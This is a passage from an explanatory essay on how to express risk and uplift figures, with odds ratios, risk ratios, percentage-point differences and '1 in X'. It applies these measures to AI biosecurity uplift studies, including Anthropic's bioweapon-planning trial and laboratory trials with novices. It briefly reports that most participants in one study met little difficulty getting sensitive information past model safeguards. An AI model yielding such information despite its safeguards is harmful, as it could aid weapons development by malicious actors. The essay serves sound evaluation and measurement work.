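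The nested-sets account also makes it less surprising that counts are sometimes worse. *How general is the natural frequency effect?* concerns joint probabilities, such as the chance that a woman both has cancer and tests positive. Fenwick and colleagues report that people were more accurate with probabilities than with counts in three of the five layouts. In those three, the probability version already showed the answer, while readers of the counts had to find and combine two numbers.

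### Stating one risk, or a change in risk

Some writers use "natural frequency" for any count. Richter, Giroldi and colleagues (2020), in *A qualitative exploration of clinicians' strategies to communicate risks to patients*, give "20 in 100 cases" as an example and say that natural frequencies seem easier to understand than percentages. But 20 in 100 is just another way of writing 20%. It doesn't spare the reader any multiplication, because there is no other number to combine it with, so the experiments on mammograms don't show whether it is clearer than the percentage.

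Trevena and colleagues recommend natural frequencies for linked events, such as a disease and a test result. For a single risk, they accept either a percentage or a simple count and see no benefit in giving both. For comparing separate risks, such as the chance of relief with a drug and with a placebo, they think percentages may work better, because each risk is then one number instead of two.

A comparison of success rates with and without AI is of this last kind, so "2% without AI and 6% with it" should be at least as easy to follow as "2 of 100 without AI and 6 of 100 with it". The statin trial described earlier is consistent with this, since people made nearly the same decisions from percentages as from counts, though more of them preferred the counts.

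It matters more that readers know whom a figure describes. Trevena and colleagues describe patients who are told that an antidepressant carries a 30–50% chance of a sexual problem. The doctor means that 30 to 50 of every 100 patients will have one, but some patients think they will have a problem in 30–50% of their own sexual encounters. A count makes this mistake less likely, because it is awkward to write "30 of 100" without saying 30 of 100 what. A percentage works equally well if the writer names the group, as in "6% of students with no laboratory training".

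Counts also help when a report describes several outcomes. Hoffrage and Koller praise a German brochure that follows 200 women through twenty years of breast screening. Sixty need further examination at some point, and 50 of those do not have cancer. Screening saves one woman from dying of the disease. Because all the counts refer to the same 200 women, a reader can weigh the one life saved against the 50 false alarms without converting anything.

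### Changing denominators and "1 in X"

A count contains two numbers, and people can pay too much attention to one of them. In an experiment reported in *When a 12.86% Mortality Is More Dangerous than 24.14%* (1997), Kimihiko Yamagishi found that people rated cancer as riskier when they read that it killed 1,286 of every 10,000 people than when they read that it killed 24.14 of every 100. The first death rate is about half the second. People seem to have reacted to the larger number of deaths and given too little weight to the size of the group.

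A related problem is that counts can encourage readers to picture the people affected and so overemphasise the risk, which Waters, Foust and colleagues (2021) call "imagining the numerator" in *Adherence of Internet-Based Cancer Risk Assessment Tools to Best Practices*. Trevena and colleagues cite some evidence that a risk seems higher as a count than as a percentage, especially to people who are less comfortable with numbers.

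Another problem arises when the denominator changes from one risk to the next, as it must in the "1 in X" format. The yearly attack probability in the earlier example, which rises from 2 in a million to 6 in a million, would go from 1 in 500,000 to 1 in about 167,000, so the only number that changes gets smaller as the risk gets larger. Trevena and colleagues consider the evidence strong that this format is harder to understand and makes risks seem higher, and they advise against it for every purpose. In *The 1-in-X Effect on the Subjective Assessment of Medical Probabilities* (2011), Stefania Pighin and colleagues also found that people judged a probability to be higher when it was written as "1 in X" than when it was written as an equal ratio with larger numbers, such as 5 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 200.

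This doesn't fit well with Yamagishi's result. If people reacted only to the first number, 5 in 1,000 would seem worse than 1 in 200. More than one bias is probably involved, so it is hard to predict how a particular count will mislead. Using the same denominator throughout avoids most of the problem, because readers then have only the numerators to compare.

### Very small probabilities

Trevena and colleagues also advise writers to choose small denominators, because people understand and remember a figure out of 100 more easily than one out of 10,000. A probability of 6 in a million can't be written as a whole number out of 100. It can be written as 0.0006%, but researchers disagree about whether percentages below 1% are harder to understand than counts. Trevena and colleagues suspect that people struggle with handling the decimal point. Someone who can't convert 1 in 1,000 into a percentage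 may still understand 0.1%.

A reader can understand such a figure, though, without any sense of whether it is large. In *Making Low Probabilities Useful* (2001), Howard Kunreuther, Nathan Novemsky and Daniel Kahneman told people about a chemical plant that might kill somebody living nearby, with a stated probability of 1 in 100,000, 1 in a million or 1 in 10 million. People who saw only one of these figures judged the plant about equally risky whichever it was, even though the highest was a hundred times the lowest. People could tell the probabilities apart only when they had a good deal of context, such as descriptions of more familiar accidents with a range of probabilities.

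This is a particular problem for absolute figures. If officials react in the same way, a yearly attack probability of 6 in a million will alarm or reassure them about as much as one of 60 in a million. They would notice the tenfold difference if they saw both figures together, but a report usually gives an estimate for only one model.

Comparing a risk with other hazards can mislead people too. Waters and colleagues suggest that writers consider such comparisons, but note that some researchers object because readers may find the comparisons condescending and reject the information. A comparison of probabilities also leaves out how many people each event would kill, so a reader who hears that an attack is as likely as a fatal car crash may underestimate the danger.

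Verbal descriptions can help readers interpret a probability, but readers also need the number. Waters and colleagues point out that a "small" risk can mean 2% to one person and 10% to another. They also cite research suggesting that people may regard anything below 20% as low, whereas doctors would consider a 3% chance of lung cancer within six years to be high.

### One year or thirty?

Any absolute risk needs a time period. Waters and colleagues give the example of a 7% risk of breast cancer, which is high over the next five years but low over a lifetime. For rare events, a longer period also helps by producing a number that people are used to.

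Suppose the chance of a certain kind of attack is 1 in 1,000 each year. The chance of a year without one is 0.999, so the chance of thirty such years in a row is 0.999 multiplied by itself thirty times, or about 0.970. The chance of at least one attack in thirty years is what remains:

1 − 0.999³⁰ ≈ 0.030, or about 3%

Multiplying 0.1% by 30 gives nearly the same answer, but this shortcut works only when the total is small. With a yearly risk of 1 in 10, it would give 300%, while the correct figure is about 96%.

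The formula assumes that the risk is the same every year and that what happens in one year doesn't affect the next. Neither assumption is reliable for AI, since models and safeguards change quickly and an attack would presumably lead governments to respond. If the yearly risk were 1 in 1,000 for fifteen years and 2 in 1,000 for the next fifteen, the thirty-year risk would be about 4.4%.

A longer period can make the same risk look more serious, so the period should fit the decision. Thirty years makes sense for someone planning a country's defences against epidemics, who will live with the risk for that long, but less sense for deciding whether to release one AI model, which a better model may replace within months.

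### What would the count be a count of?

The mammogram example counts women. For a rare attack, one could count people, attempts or years, and these give different numbers. An uplift study counts people, as in "6 of 100 participants pass a test." Counting attempts would show how many of every 1,000 attacks succeed, but nobody has a complete list of attempts, because some fail early and stay secret. Counting years would show how many years in 1,000 include a successful attack. If 6 of every 1,000 attempts succeed and somebody tries once every ten years on average, about 0.6 years in 1,000 will include a successful attack.

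Someone who estimates "an attack in 10 of 1,000 years" is expressing a degree of belief, about 1% confidence that an attack will succeed in a given year. Doctors can base the similar-sounding "cancer in 10 of 1,000 women" on examinations of 1,000 women, but nobody has observed 1,000 years in which people had AI models.

The historical record doesn't provide an observed rate to replace such a belief. Suppose that fifty years have passed without an attack of this kind. If the yearly probability is 1 in 1,000, the chance of that happening is about 95%. If it is 10 in 1,000, the chance is still about 61%. The record is unsurprising under either estimate, even though one is ten times the other. Most of those years also came before capable AI models existed.

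A degree of belief can still be well or badly founded. If a forecaster gives each of 1,000 different events a 1% chance and about 10 of them happen, that is a reason to trust the forecaster's next 1% estimate, at least on similar subjects. But the 1,000 in that case is a number of forecasts, not years. Writing "the experts put the chance of an attack next year at about 1%" makes it clear that the figure is a judgement, whereas "10 in 1,000 years" suggests that it comes from a count of actual attacks.

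## What do published claims such as "four times more accurate" mean?

A study of computer-based biology tasks reported that novices with AI were "4.16× more accurate", which is almost certainly an odds ratio. In the same results, they were about three and a half times as likely to answer a question correctly, a gain of 12 or 13 percentage points. Anthropic's figure of "2.53×" for its model Claude Opus 4 is a ratio of average marks for written plans and cannot be converted into a ratio of success rates.

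### Where the 4.16 comes from

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested 57 people who had little or no experience of complex biological experiments. The study used eight sets of in silico (computer-based) tasks, with time limits from 90 minutes to 13 hours. In the control condition, people could search the web but had to avoid AI, including the AI summaries in search results. In the AI-assisted condition, they could use several models together, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from the first half of 2025.

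Ten of the participants, mostly from fields such as English, film and psychology, answered the written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between working with AI and without it. The other 47, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, did the long coding tasks, usually one each. The organisers assigned each of these 47 to work either with AI or without it.

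Zhang and colleagues write in their abstract that novices with AI were "4.16× more accurate than controls", with a 95% confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87. In the results section, they label the same interval an odds-ratio interval and report that AI raised accuracy from approximately 5% to over 17%. The abstract listed by ICLR, a machine learning conference, has the same wording, and neither abstract mentions odds.

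A little arithmetic supports the label in the results section. If 4.16 were a risk ratio, a baseline of 5% would rise to 20.8%, and "over 17%" would be an odd way to describe that. If it is an odds ratio, the calculation starts from the odds at 5%, which are 5 to 95, or about 0.053:

0.053 × 4.16 ≈ 0.219, and 0.219 ÷ 1.219 ≈ 18%

Since the 5% is rounded, this fits "over 17%" well. Dividing 17% by 5% gives a risk ratio of 3.4, and dividing 18% by 5% gives 3.6. The absolute uplift is 12 or 13 percentage points, which is about one more correct answer for every eight questions.

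Converting the interval in the same way, with the baseline held at 5%, turns odds ratios of 2.63 and 6.87 into accuracies of about 12% and 27%, or risk ratios of about 2.4 and 5.3. Reading the odds ratio as a risk ratio exaggerates the effect by about a fifth, but even the low end of the interval is a considerable improvement.

The phrase "times more" is also ambiguous. Some readers take "four times more accurate" to mean five times as accurate, just as "100% more" means twice as much. Wording such as "three and a half times as accurate, up from 5%" avoids this ambiguity.

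### What the percentages count

Zhang and colleagues report the 5% and 17% figures "after adjusting for variability", and they are not simple averages of people's scores. The main text gives AI-assisted scores for seven tasks or task sets, all between 25% and 78%, so no ordinary average of them could be 17%.

The likely explanation is that the two rates are a statistical model's estimates for a typical person on a typical question. Models of right and wrong answers usually work in log-odds, and the success rate they give for a typical question can be much lower than the average success rate across all questions. Suppose people get half of the questions right 1% of the time and the other half right 50% of the time. The average is 25.5%, but a question midway between the two kinds in log-odds has a success rate of only 9%. If this explanation is right, 12 points understates the average gain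 on the questions people actually faced.

This study also counts correct answers, whereas the formulas given earlier count people who passed. The difference matters a great deal here because ten people supplied all the answers for six of the eight task sets. An average gain of 12 points could mean that all ten improved by 12 points, or that two improved by 60 and the rest didn't improve at all. A single accuracy figure can't distinguish these cases, though someone worried about misuse would probably find the second more alarming because it means AI made two people fairly competent.

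Zhang and colleagues also write in the abstract that 89.6% of participants "reported little difficulty" in getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. In the results section, they write that these participants gave no indication of difficulty, so the 89.6% includes anyone who never mentioned the subject. The published percentages for people with AI are consistent with a total of 77, but only 57 people took part in the whole study, so some were probably counted more than once, perhaps once for each task set they worked on.

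### The scale changes which result looks worst

The overall figure combines very different results, four of which are in the table. The Virology Capabilities Test is about solving problems in virology experiments, and the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test covers practical work with organisms that cause disease. The other two results come from long tasks for people who can program, one from a collection called ABC-Bench and one called Long-Form Virology.

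| Task or task set | Score without AI | Score with AI | Ratio | Difference | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 5.4 | +22.6 points | 7.1 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 4.0 | +30.9 points | 6.1 |
| ABC-Bench fragment task | 16.7% | 77.8% | 4.7 | +61.1 points | 17.5 |
| Long-Form Virology | 58.2% | 53.4% | 0.9 | −4.8 points | 0.8 |

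The Virology Capabilities Test has the largest ratio but the smallest gain in points of the three results that improved. The fragment task has the largest gain, with AI adding nearly three times as many points as on the Virology Capabilities Test. The difference in points is the better guide to how much more often novices get a task right. Which result is the most worrying also depends on how much each task matters to someone trying to cause harm.

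The odds ratios show how badly the confusion over the headline figure could have turned out. Someone who read 17.5 as a risk ratio would conclude that AI made people 17 times as successful at the fragment task. That is impossible, because a score that starts at 16.7% can rise to at most six times its starting value. (The odds ratios treat each score as a share of correct answers. This is doubtful for the coding tasks, where people may have received part marks.)

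The fragment result also comes from very few people. Zhang and colleagues list 15 participants for each ABC-Bench task, and the two scores match 1 success among 6 people without AI and 7 among 9 with it. If those were the counts, one more success without AI would have cut the ratio from 4.7 to 2.3 and the difference from 61 points to 44.

On Long-Form Virology, the two groups' scores were statistically similar. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because they gave everyone the scientific paper on which the task was based, so participants had to interpret the paper but not find it. The control group therefore already had much of the help an AI model could have offered. Because the control group scored 58%, even perfect scores with AI would have been only 1.7 times as high.

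### Novices, experts and models alone

Zhang and colleagues also report that novices with AI outperformed experts on three of the four task sets for which they had expert scores. The experts were biologists with internet access, and the ratios are much smaller in this comparison. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with AI scored 27.7% and experts scored 22.2%, a ratio of 1.25 and a difference of 5.5 percentage points. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, novices with AI scored 41.3% and experts scored 31.0%. Experts did better on a test of molecular biology, scoring 32.5% against 25.3% for novices with AI.

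These comparisons favour the novices. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the novices had up to 90 minutes on these three tests. Some of the novices' apparent advantage over the experts may come from the extra time. The main comparison, between novices with AI and novices without it, doesn't have this problem.

The models often did better alone than the novices did with them. On the molecular biology test, the best model scored 49.2%, nearly twice what novices with AI scored. A novice who copied that model's answers would have gained much more than the novices in the study did, so the 4.16 figure reflects how these particular people used the models they had, and others might use them better.

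Performance at a desk may also predict performance in a laboratory poorly. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, 5.2% of people with AI completed the core laboratory tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it.

### Anthropic's "2.53×"

In a 2025 trial, Anthropic asked people to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days. The control group had basic internet access, and the AI-assisted groups also had a version of Claude without its safeguards. Deloitte, a consulting firm, marked the plans against a rubric that covered the main steps. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 gives these averages:

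| Group | Average score | Difference from control | Reported ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | | |
| With Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 17 points | 1.70 |
| With Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 38 points | 2.53 |

Dividing the printed averages gives 1.68 and 2.52, so Anthropic presumably divided the unrounded ones.

Anthropic reports the ratios to two decimal places, far more precision than groups of this size can support. It also doesn't explain what "±" means in its account of the trial, which affects how wide the intervals are. The next table gives approximate 95% intervals for Opus 4 under each of the usual meanings, assuming nine people in each group. The standard error, unlike the standard deviation, describes how far the group's average is likely to be from the true average.

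| If "±" is | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| The standard deviation | 25 to 51 points | 1.7 to 3.7 |
| A 95% confidence interval | 21 to 55 points | 1.5 to 4.2 |
| The standard error | −1 to 77 points | 0.8 to 8.3 |

Opus 4 clearly helped people get higher marks on either of the first two readings, but on the last, the trial would be too small to rule out that Opus 4 made no difference.

### Why a ratio of marks is not a ratio of successes

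A mark of 63% does not mean that a plan has a 63% chance of working, so the "2.53×" figure does not show that people with Opus 4 were two and a half times as likely to succeed.

In Anthropic's own results, every participant, with or without AI, made at least one critical failure. If success means writing a plan without a critical failure, the success rate was zero in all three groups, so the difference between them was zero and the ratio was undefined. Yet average marks rose by a factor of 2.53.

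The marks can also understate the effect on success. Suppose a plan works only if ten separate steps are all right, and AI raises the chance of getting each step right from 25% to 63%. The average mark rises by a factor of 2.5. If success at one step doesn't affect the others, the chance that the whole plan works rises from about one in a million to about one in a hundred, a factor of roughly 10,000. If the plan also needs an eleventh step that nobody can manage, with or without AI, the average mark still rises by a factor of 2.5, but the chance of success stays at zero.

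A ratio of marks also depends on how many easy marks the rubric contains. Suppose 20 of the 100 marks in Anthropic's trial were for basic points that everybody got right, and Deloitte had left them out. The control group's average would fall from 25 out of 100 to 5 out of 80, and the Opus 4 group's from 63 out of 100 to 43 out of 80. The ratio would rise from 2.5 to 8.6, though nobody had written a better plan. The difference would grow only from 38 percentage points to 47.5. This is because a ratio is meaningful only when zero means none of the thing measured. That is true of a count of successes, but whoever writes a rubric chooses how much someone can know and still score zero.

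The rubric changed between Anthropic's trials. The company's ratio of 1.53 for the earlier model Claude Sonnet 3.7 comes from Deloitte's updated rubric. Using one rubric for all the models makes the comparison fairer, and the ordering of Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 is more informative than any single ratio.

### A good control group limits the ratio

Because nobody can score more than 100%, the ratio can't exceed 100% divided by the control group's average. The control group in Anthropic's trial averaged 25%, so the reported uplift would have been only 4 times even if every participant with Opus 4 had written a perfect plan. That is below the 5 times that Anthropic had said would indicate significant additional risk.

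If the control group had averaged 10%, the largest possible ratio would have been 10, and if it had averaged 50%, the largest would have been 2. Recruiting more capable participants or letting the control group use better tools therefore lowers the largest ratio that any model could achieve. The largest possible difference falls proportionally less, from 90 percentage points when the control group averages 10% to 50 points when it averages 50%.

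The same problem probably affected a laboratory pilot that Anthropic ran in 2024. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports that eight people carried out basic laboratory procedures, some with a version of Claude and others with only the internet. The company found no evidence of uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well, including the people without AI. When the control group succeeds at nearly everything, a model has almost no opportunity to help, so a ratio close to 1 is weak evidence of what it could do on harder tasks. Even without this problem, eight people would have been too few to detect anything but an enormous effect.

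In the same article, Anthropic describes the planning trial without using the ratio in the text. It says that participants with Claude 4 models received "much higher scores" and made substantially fewer critical failures. The number of critical failures is arguably more useful than the average score, because these are the mistakes that would stop a plan from working. But someone who read only the article could miss that every participant made at least one critical failure.

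### Reporting the gain in points

Researchers can report a difference in scores as points instead of a ratio. In January 2024, OpenAI published a study in which 50 biology experts and 50 students worked on questions about creating biological threats, either with the internet alone or with GPT-4 as well. On a 10-point scale for accuracy, the experts with GPT-4 scored an average of 0.88 points higher than those without it, and the students 0.25 points higher. Neither difference was statistically significant.

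A gain in points avoids some of the trouble with ratios, since it stays the same if a marker gives everyone an extra point. It is also harder to mistake for a multiple of the risk. But it doesn't measure a success rate either. An average gain of 0.88 points could come from small improvements to nearly every answer or large improvements to a few, and it doesn't show whether anyone went from an answer that would fail to one that would work.

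### Working days and participants' opinions

Anthropic has since reported other kinds of figures. The newest come from tests of Claude Mythos 5.2, which the company announced in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* in November 2026. The system card, quoted in the blogger thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, describes an exercise in which participants worked with the model on two scientific scenarios, one about viruses that infect bacteria and one about rare-earth elements. Graders estimated that people without Mythos 5.2 would need 15 working days to reproduce the submissions. The equivalent estimate for an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 8.4 days.

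That is 79% more time, or 6.6 more working days. Both figures are easy to understand, and saving three weeks' work matters to someone with limited time or money. But they depend on the graders' judgement of work that nobody did. A control group would have shown how far people got without the model. The estimate can also rise if submissions get longer or more elaborate without getting better.

No report scored higher than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, so the model saved time on plans that the graders thought unlikely to work. If a developer reported only the 15 days, the model would seem more dangerous than it does from the full results. The feasibility scores alone would leave out a large saving of effort.

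Anthropic also counted the participants who said they could not have completed the task within 16 hours without the model. There were 13 of 16 in the virus scenario and 14 of 16 in the other. These counts improve on a bare ratio because they have clear denominators, but they record only opinions, since the participants never tried the task without the model.

Such opinions may be unreliable. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, when people with AI said they were 100% confident in an answer, they were right only about 45% of the time. People might be better at judging what they could have done without help than at judging whether an answer is right. Even so, 13 of 16 is evidence of how useful the model seemed, and shouldn't be read as an 81% fall in the success rate without AI.

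In the summaries of its September 2026 system cards, Anthropic states its conclusions about biological and chemical weapons in words rather than numbers. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a model that could "meaningfully help" someone with a basic technical background to make a known weapon. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, judges that Opus 5.5 differs "only modestly" from Mythos 5.1. These words avoid the false precision of "2.53×", but "meaningfully" could describe a rise in success from 5% to 17% or from 1% to 2%.

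## What happens to each measure when few people succeed without AI?

When few people succeed without AI, researchers can measure the difference between the two success rates fairly precisely but learn very little about their ratio. If nobody in the control group succeeds, the ratio can't be calculated. That is a problem because real attackers may have a much lower baseline than the students in a trial, and doctors usually use ratios to apply a trial's results to people with a different baseline. Whether a ratio for AI assistance also applies to a group with a low baseline depends on why that baseline is low.

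### One trial, two intervals

The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues ran from June to August 2025. Its main outcome was completing all three core tasks, which 5 of 76 people (6.6%) did without AI and 4 of 77 (5.2%) did with it. The risk ratio is 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), and the difference is −1.4 percentage points (interval −9.9 to 6.9).

Anyone with the four counts can work out the interval for the difference. Newcombe's method, which the researchers used, starts with a separate interval for each group's true success rate. These are 2.8% to 14.5% without AI and 2.0% to 12.6% with it. So the true rate with AI could be up to 7.4 points higher than the observed one, and the true rate without AI could be up to 3.7 points lower. Both are unlikely to be that far out at once, so the method combines the two errors like the sides of a right-angled triangle instead of adding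 them:

−1.4 + √(7.4² + 3.7²) ≈ 6.9 percentage points

The same calculation with the opposite errors, 3.2 and 7.9 points, gives the lower limit of −9.9.

Both intervals come from the same nine successes. The interval for the ratio includes everything from AI cutting the success rate by three quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6. The interval for the difference runs from 10 fewer successes per 100 people with AI to about 7 more. The trial therefore shows that these models did not let a large share of novices complete the work in eight weeks, but it provides almost no evidence on whether AI doubles a novice's chances.

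The trial contradicts the percentage-point gains that were expected from AI but not the expected ratios, largely because the tasks were much harder than expected. When they planned the trial, Hong and colleagues assumed that AI would raise success from 18.8% to 40.4%. In a separate survey, experts and experienced forecasters predicted a rise from 12% to 27%. The ratios, 2.1 and 2.25, both lie inside the trial's interval for the ratio, but the gains of 21.6 and 15 percentage points lie far outside its interval for the difference. The researchers calculate that, at the baseline they observed, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

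The trial was designed to estimate the difference in success rates, but the paper's main text compares the groups using ratios and gives the differences in an appendix.

### Easier and harder tasks in the same trial

The published ratio and difference for each task are enough to calculate the number of successes. The table lists the main outcome and four of the individual tasks, from lowest baseline to highest.

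| Outcome | Without AI | With AI | Risk ratio (95% interval) | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5 of 76 | 4 of 77 | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) | −1.4 (−9.9 to 6.9) |
| RNA measurement | 5 of 76 | 8 of 77 | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) | 3.8 (−5.6 to 13.4) |
| Production of a harmless virus | 9 of 76 | 14 of 77 | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) | 6.3 (−5.2 to 17.8) |
| Molecular cloning | 14 of 76 | 12 of 77 | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) | −2.8 (−14.9 to 9.2) |
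| Cell culture | 42 of 76 | 53 of 77 | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) | 13.6 (−1.8 to 28.1) |

The groups are the same size in every row, but going down the table, the intervals for the ratio get narrower and those for the difference get wider. RNA measurement has the largest ratio, based on 13 successes across both groups. Cell culture has a smaller ratio but by far the largest difference, with the success rate rising from 55.3% to 68.8%.

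Cell culture also has the strongest evidence of uplift, though it falls just short of statistical significance. But among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the success rates were 62.5% without AI and 79.7% with it, and the interval for the difference (1.5 to 31.8 points) excludes zero. This result should be read with some caution, because excluding people who dropped out can make the randomly assigned groups less comparable, and the researchers tested several tasks without adjusting for the number of tests.

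### What "1.42 times" means

After seeing how few people had succeeded, Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together, allowing for differences in task difficulty and participant ability. They estimated that AI multiplies success at a "typical" task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval (the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval) of 0.74 to 2.62. The upper limit matches the one for the main outcome by coincidence. They also estimated an 85.5% probability that AI helps.

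Pooling gives a more precise answer by assuming the tasks have something in common. For the three core tasks together, the pooled estimate is 1.32, even though fewer people completed them with AI than without it. The results on other tasks, where the AI-assisted group did better, pulled the estimate up. Pooling is a reasonable way to use scarce data, but the researchers chose the analysis after the trial, and 1.42 depends on the statistical model as well as the counts.

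The next table applies the estimate and its upper limit to different baselines.

| Baseline | Success rate if AI multiplies it by 1.42 | Success rate if AI multiplies it by 2.62 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.14% | 0.26% |
| 6.6% (all three core tasks) | 9.3% | 17.2% |
| 18.4% (molecular cloning) | 26.2% | 48.3% |
| 55.3% (cell culture) | 78.5% | impossible (145%) |

With the same ratio of 1.42, the increase ranges from 4 extra successes per 10,000 people to 23 per 100, depending on how many people succeed without AI. That baseline also limits the ratio, because no more than 100% of people can succeed with AI. A ratio of 2.62 is possible only if the baseline is below about 38%, and at a baseline of 55.3% the largest possible ratio is 1.8.

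The researchers' model is a logistic regression, which keeps every predicted success rate below 100%, so the ratio shrinks as the task gets easier. The figure of 1.42 is an average over hypothetical tasks of varying difficulty, so multiplying some other baseline by it doesn't give a valid estimate. Hong and colleagues write that their results exclude average effects above about 2.6 times, but they warn against using the results as a worst-case estimate, since newer models and better tools might help more. For an easy task, the 2.6 limit excludes nothing, because the success rate couldn't rise that much anyway. For a task as hard as the core sequence, it still allows almost 11 extra successes per 100 people.

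### Why the ratio becomes unstable

The precision of a ratio depends mostly on how many people succeed, and hardly at all on how many take part. Statisticians usually work with the logarithm of the risk ratio, whose standard error is approximately

√(1/a + 1/c − 1/n₁ − 1/n₀)

where *a* and *c* are the numbers of successes with and without AI, and *n*₁ and *n*₀ are the sizes of the two groups. For the main outcome of the trial, the successes contribute 1/4 + 1/5 = 0.45, and the group sizes subtract only 0.03. The standard error is about 0.65, so the 95% interval extends from the ratio divided by 3.6 to the ratio multiplied by 3.6.

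Suppose one trial finds 1 success in 100 people without AI and 2 in 100 with it, and a second trial, ten times as large, finds 1 in 1,000 and 2 in 1,000. The confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 0.2 to 22 in both trials, but the interval for the difference is about a tenth as wide in the larger trial. In either trial, one more success without AI would have halved the ratio from 2 to 1.

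If nobody in the control group succeeds, calculating the ratio means dividing by zero. Statisticians sometimes avoid this by adding half a success and half a failure to each group. If 4 of 77 people succeeded with AI and none of 76 without it, this adjustment would give a ratio of 8.9. Adding a tenth instead of a half would give about 40, so the ratio depends almost entirely on an arbitrary choice. The difference can be calculated without any adjustment and would be 5.2 percentage points, with an interval of −0.6 to 12.6.

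The odds ratio is no better than the risk ratio, since the two are nearly equal when successes are rare and both require dividing by zero when nobody succeeds without AI. *Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (Colnet, Josse and colleagues, 2023) points out that the number needed to treat is infinite when a treatment makes no difference, so its confidence interval is hard to describe whenever the result isn't statistically significant. In the laboratory trial, the interval would run from one extra success for every 14 or 15 people given AI, through infinity, to one fewer success for every 10.

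But a difference close to zero can be falsely reassuring. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 people would succeed without AI and 10 in 1,000 with it. A trial with about 76 people in each group would most likely record no successes without AI and one or none with it. The researchers could correctly report that any gain was below about seven percentage points and still miss a tenfold increase. If many people were likely to try, that increase could matter a lot.

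### How a ten-person pilot coped

These problems are extreme in very small studies. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* reports a pilot that Ethan Romero-Severson and colleagues ran with ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees who had never worked at a laboratory bench. Five of them had ChatGPT. The task took three days, and people who failed could try once more.

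| Definition of success | Without AI | With AI | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished on the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 3 | 40 points |
| Finished within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 1.3 | 20 points |
| Made a product that a laboratory test confirmed | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 1.5 | 20 points |

(The text mentions only one extra success in the control group on the second attempt, but the results table and the final total both have two.)

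A writer could truthfully say that AI tripled the success rate or that AI raised it by 33 percentage points, but neither claim would mean much. If AI had no effect, luck alone would give the AI-assisted group a lead this large on the first attempt about one time in four. Staff also helped participants who were stuck, which probably raised success in both groups.

Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that uplift studies shouldn't aim for statistical significance. They recommend "description over power", meaning that researchers should record where people get stuck, which mistakes they make and how they use the AI. While preparing the pilot, for example, they noticed that an earlier version of ChatGPT often told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. A study of any size can produce an observation like that, which helps explain why an AI model fails to help.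 But the observation doesn't show how often the model would help, which officials also need to know.

Their advice on choosing tasks makes the problem with ratios worse. They prefer tasks that very few people, or none, can complete without AI, because AI has little room to help on an easy task. But when so few people succeed without AI, the ratio will be unstable or undefined. They also suggest giving AI to at least 100 people to detect successes that occur about 1% of the time. Even then, the chance of seeing at least one success is only 63%, and one success would be almost useless for estimating a ratio.

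A better suggestion is to divide the work into segments and let people attempt each one even if they failed the one before. More people will pass a single segment than the whole task, so there are more successes to compare. Hong and colleagues did something similar when they tracked 22 steps within four of the tasks. On 21 of those steps, more people succeeded in the AI-assisted group than in the control group. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the same people pass through successive steps and an early lead carries forward. Still, it suggests that AI helped people get started, which the main outcome could not show.

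### Carrying a result over to a lower baseline

Suppose a study finds that AI raises success from 5% to 17%, about the rates Zhang and colleagues report for answers to biology questions, but only 0.1% of the people who might attempt a real attack would succeed at the same task without AI. Predicting how many of them would succeed with AI requires assuming that one of the measures is the same for them as in the study. The table gives the prediction under each assumption, both for this group and for a group with a baseline of 50%. The measure in the last row is the share of people who fail with AI divided by the share who fail without it.

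| Measure that stays the same | Value in the study | Prediction for a 0.1% baseline | Prediction for a 50% baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk ratio | 3.4 | 0.34% | impossible (170%) |
| Odds ratio | 3.9 | 0.39% | 80% |
| Difference | 12 points | 12.1% | 62% |
| Ratio of failures | 0.87 | 12.7% | 56% |

For the group that starts at 0.1%, the first two assumptions give 3 or 4 successes per 1,000 people and the last two give more than 120. The study's data can't show which assumption is right, because they cover only one baseline.

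Medical guidelines favour the ratio. According to Huitfeldt (2022), in *Mindel C. Sheps*, the Cochrane Handbook and the GRADE guidelines, both widely used for judging medical evidence, tell clinicians to combine a patient's own baseline risk with the relative risk from a trial. Colnet and colleagues give an example in which this works very well. Drugs for high blood pressure cut the five-year risk of stroke to 0.6 times its starting value, whether people started at 1.5% or 20%. The risk fell by 0.6 percentage points in the first group and 8 points in the second, so a doctor who applied either group's difference to the other would have been badly wrong.

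The statins mentioned earlier follow the same pattern, but two examples don't show that it holds generally. Huitfeldt, Fox and colleagues (2021) note in *Shall we count the living or the dead?* that not all researchers believe relative risks are stable, and that the theoretical support for this belief is unclear.

### The dispute over odds ratios

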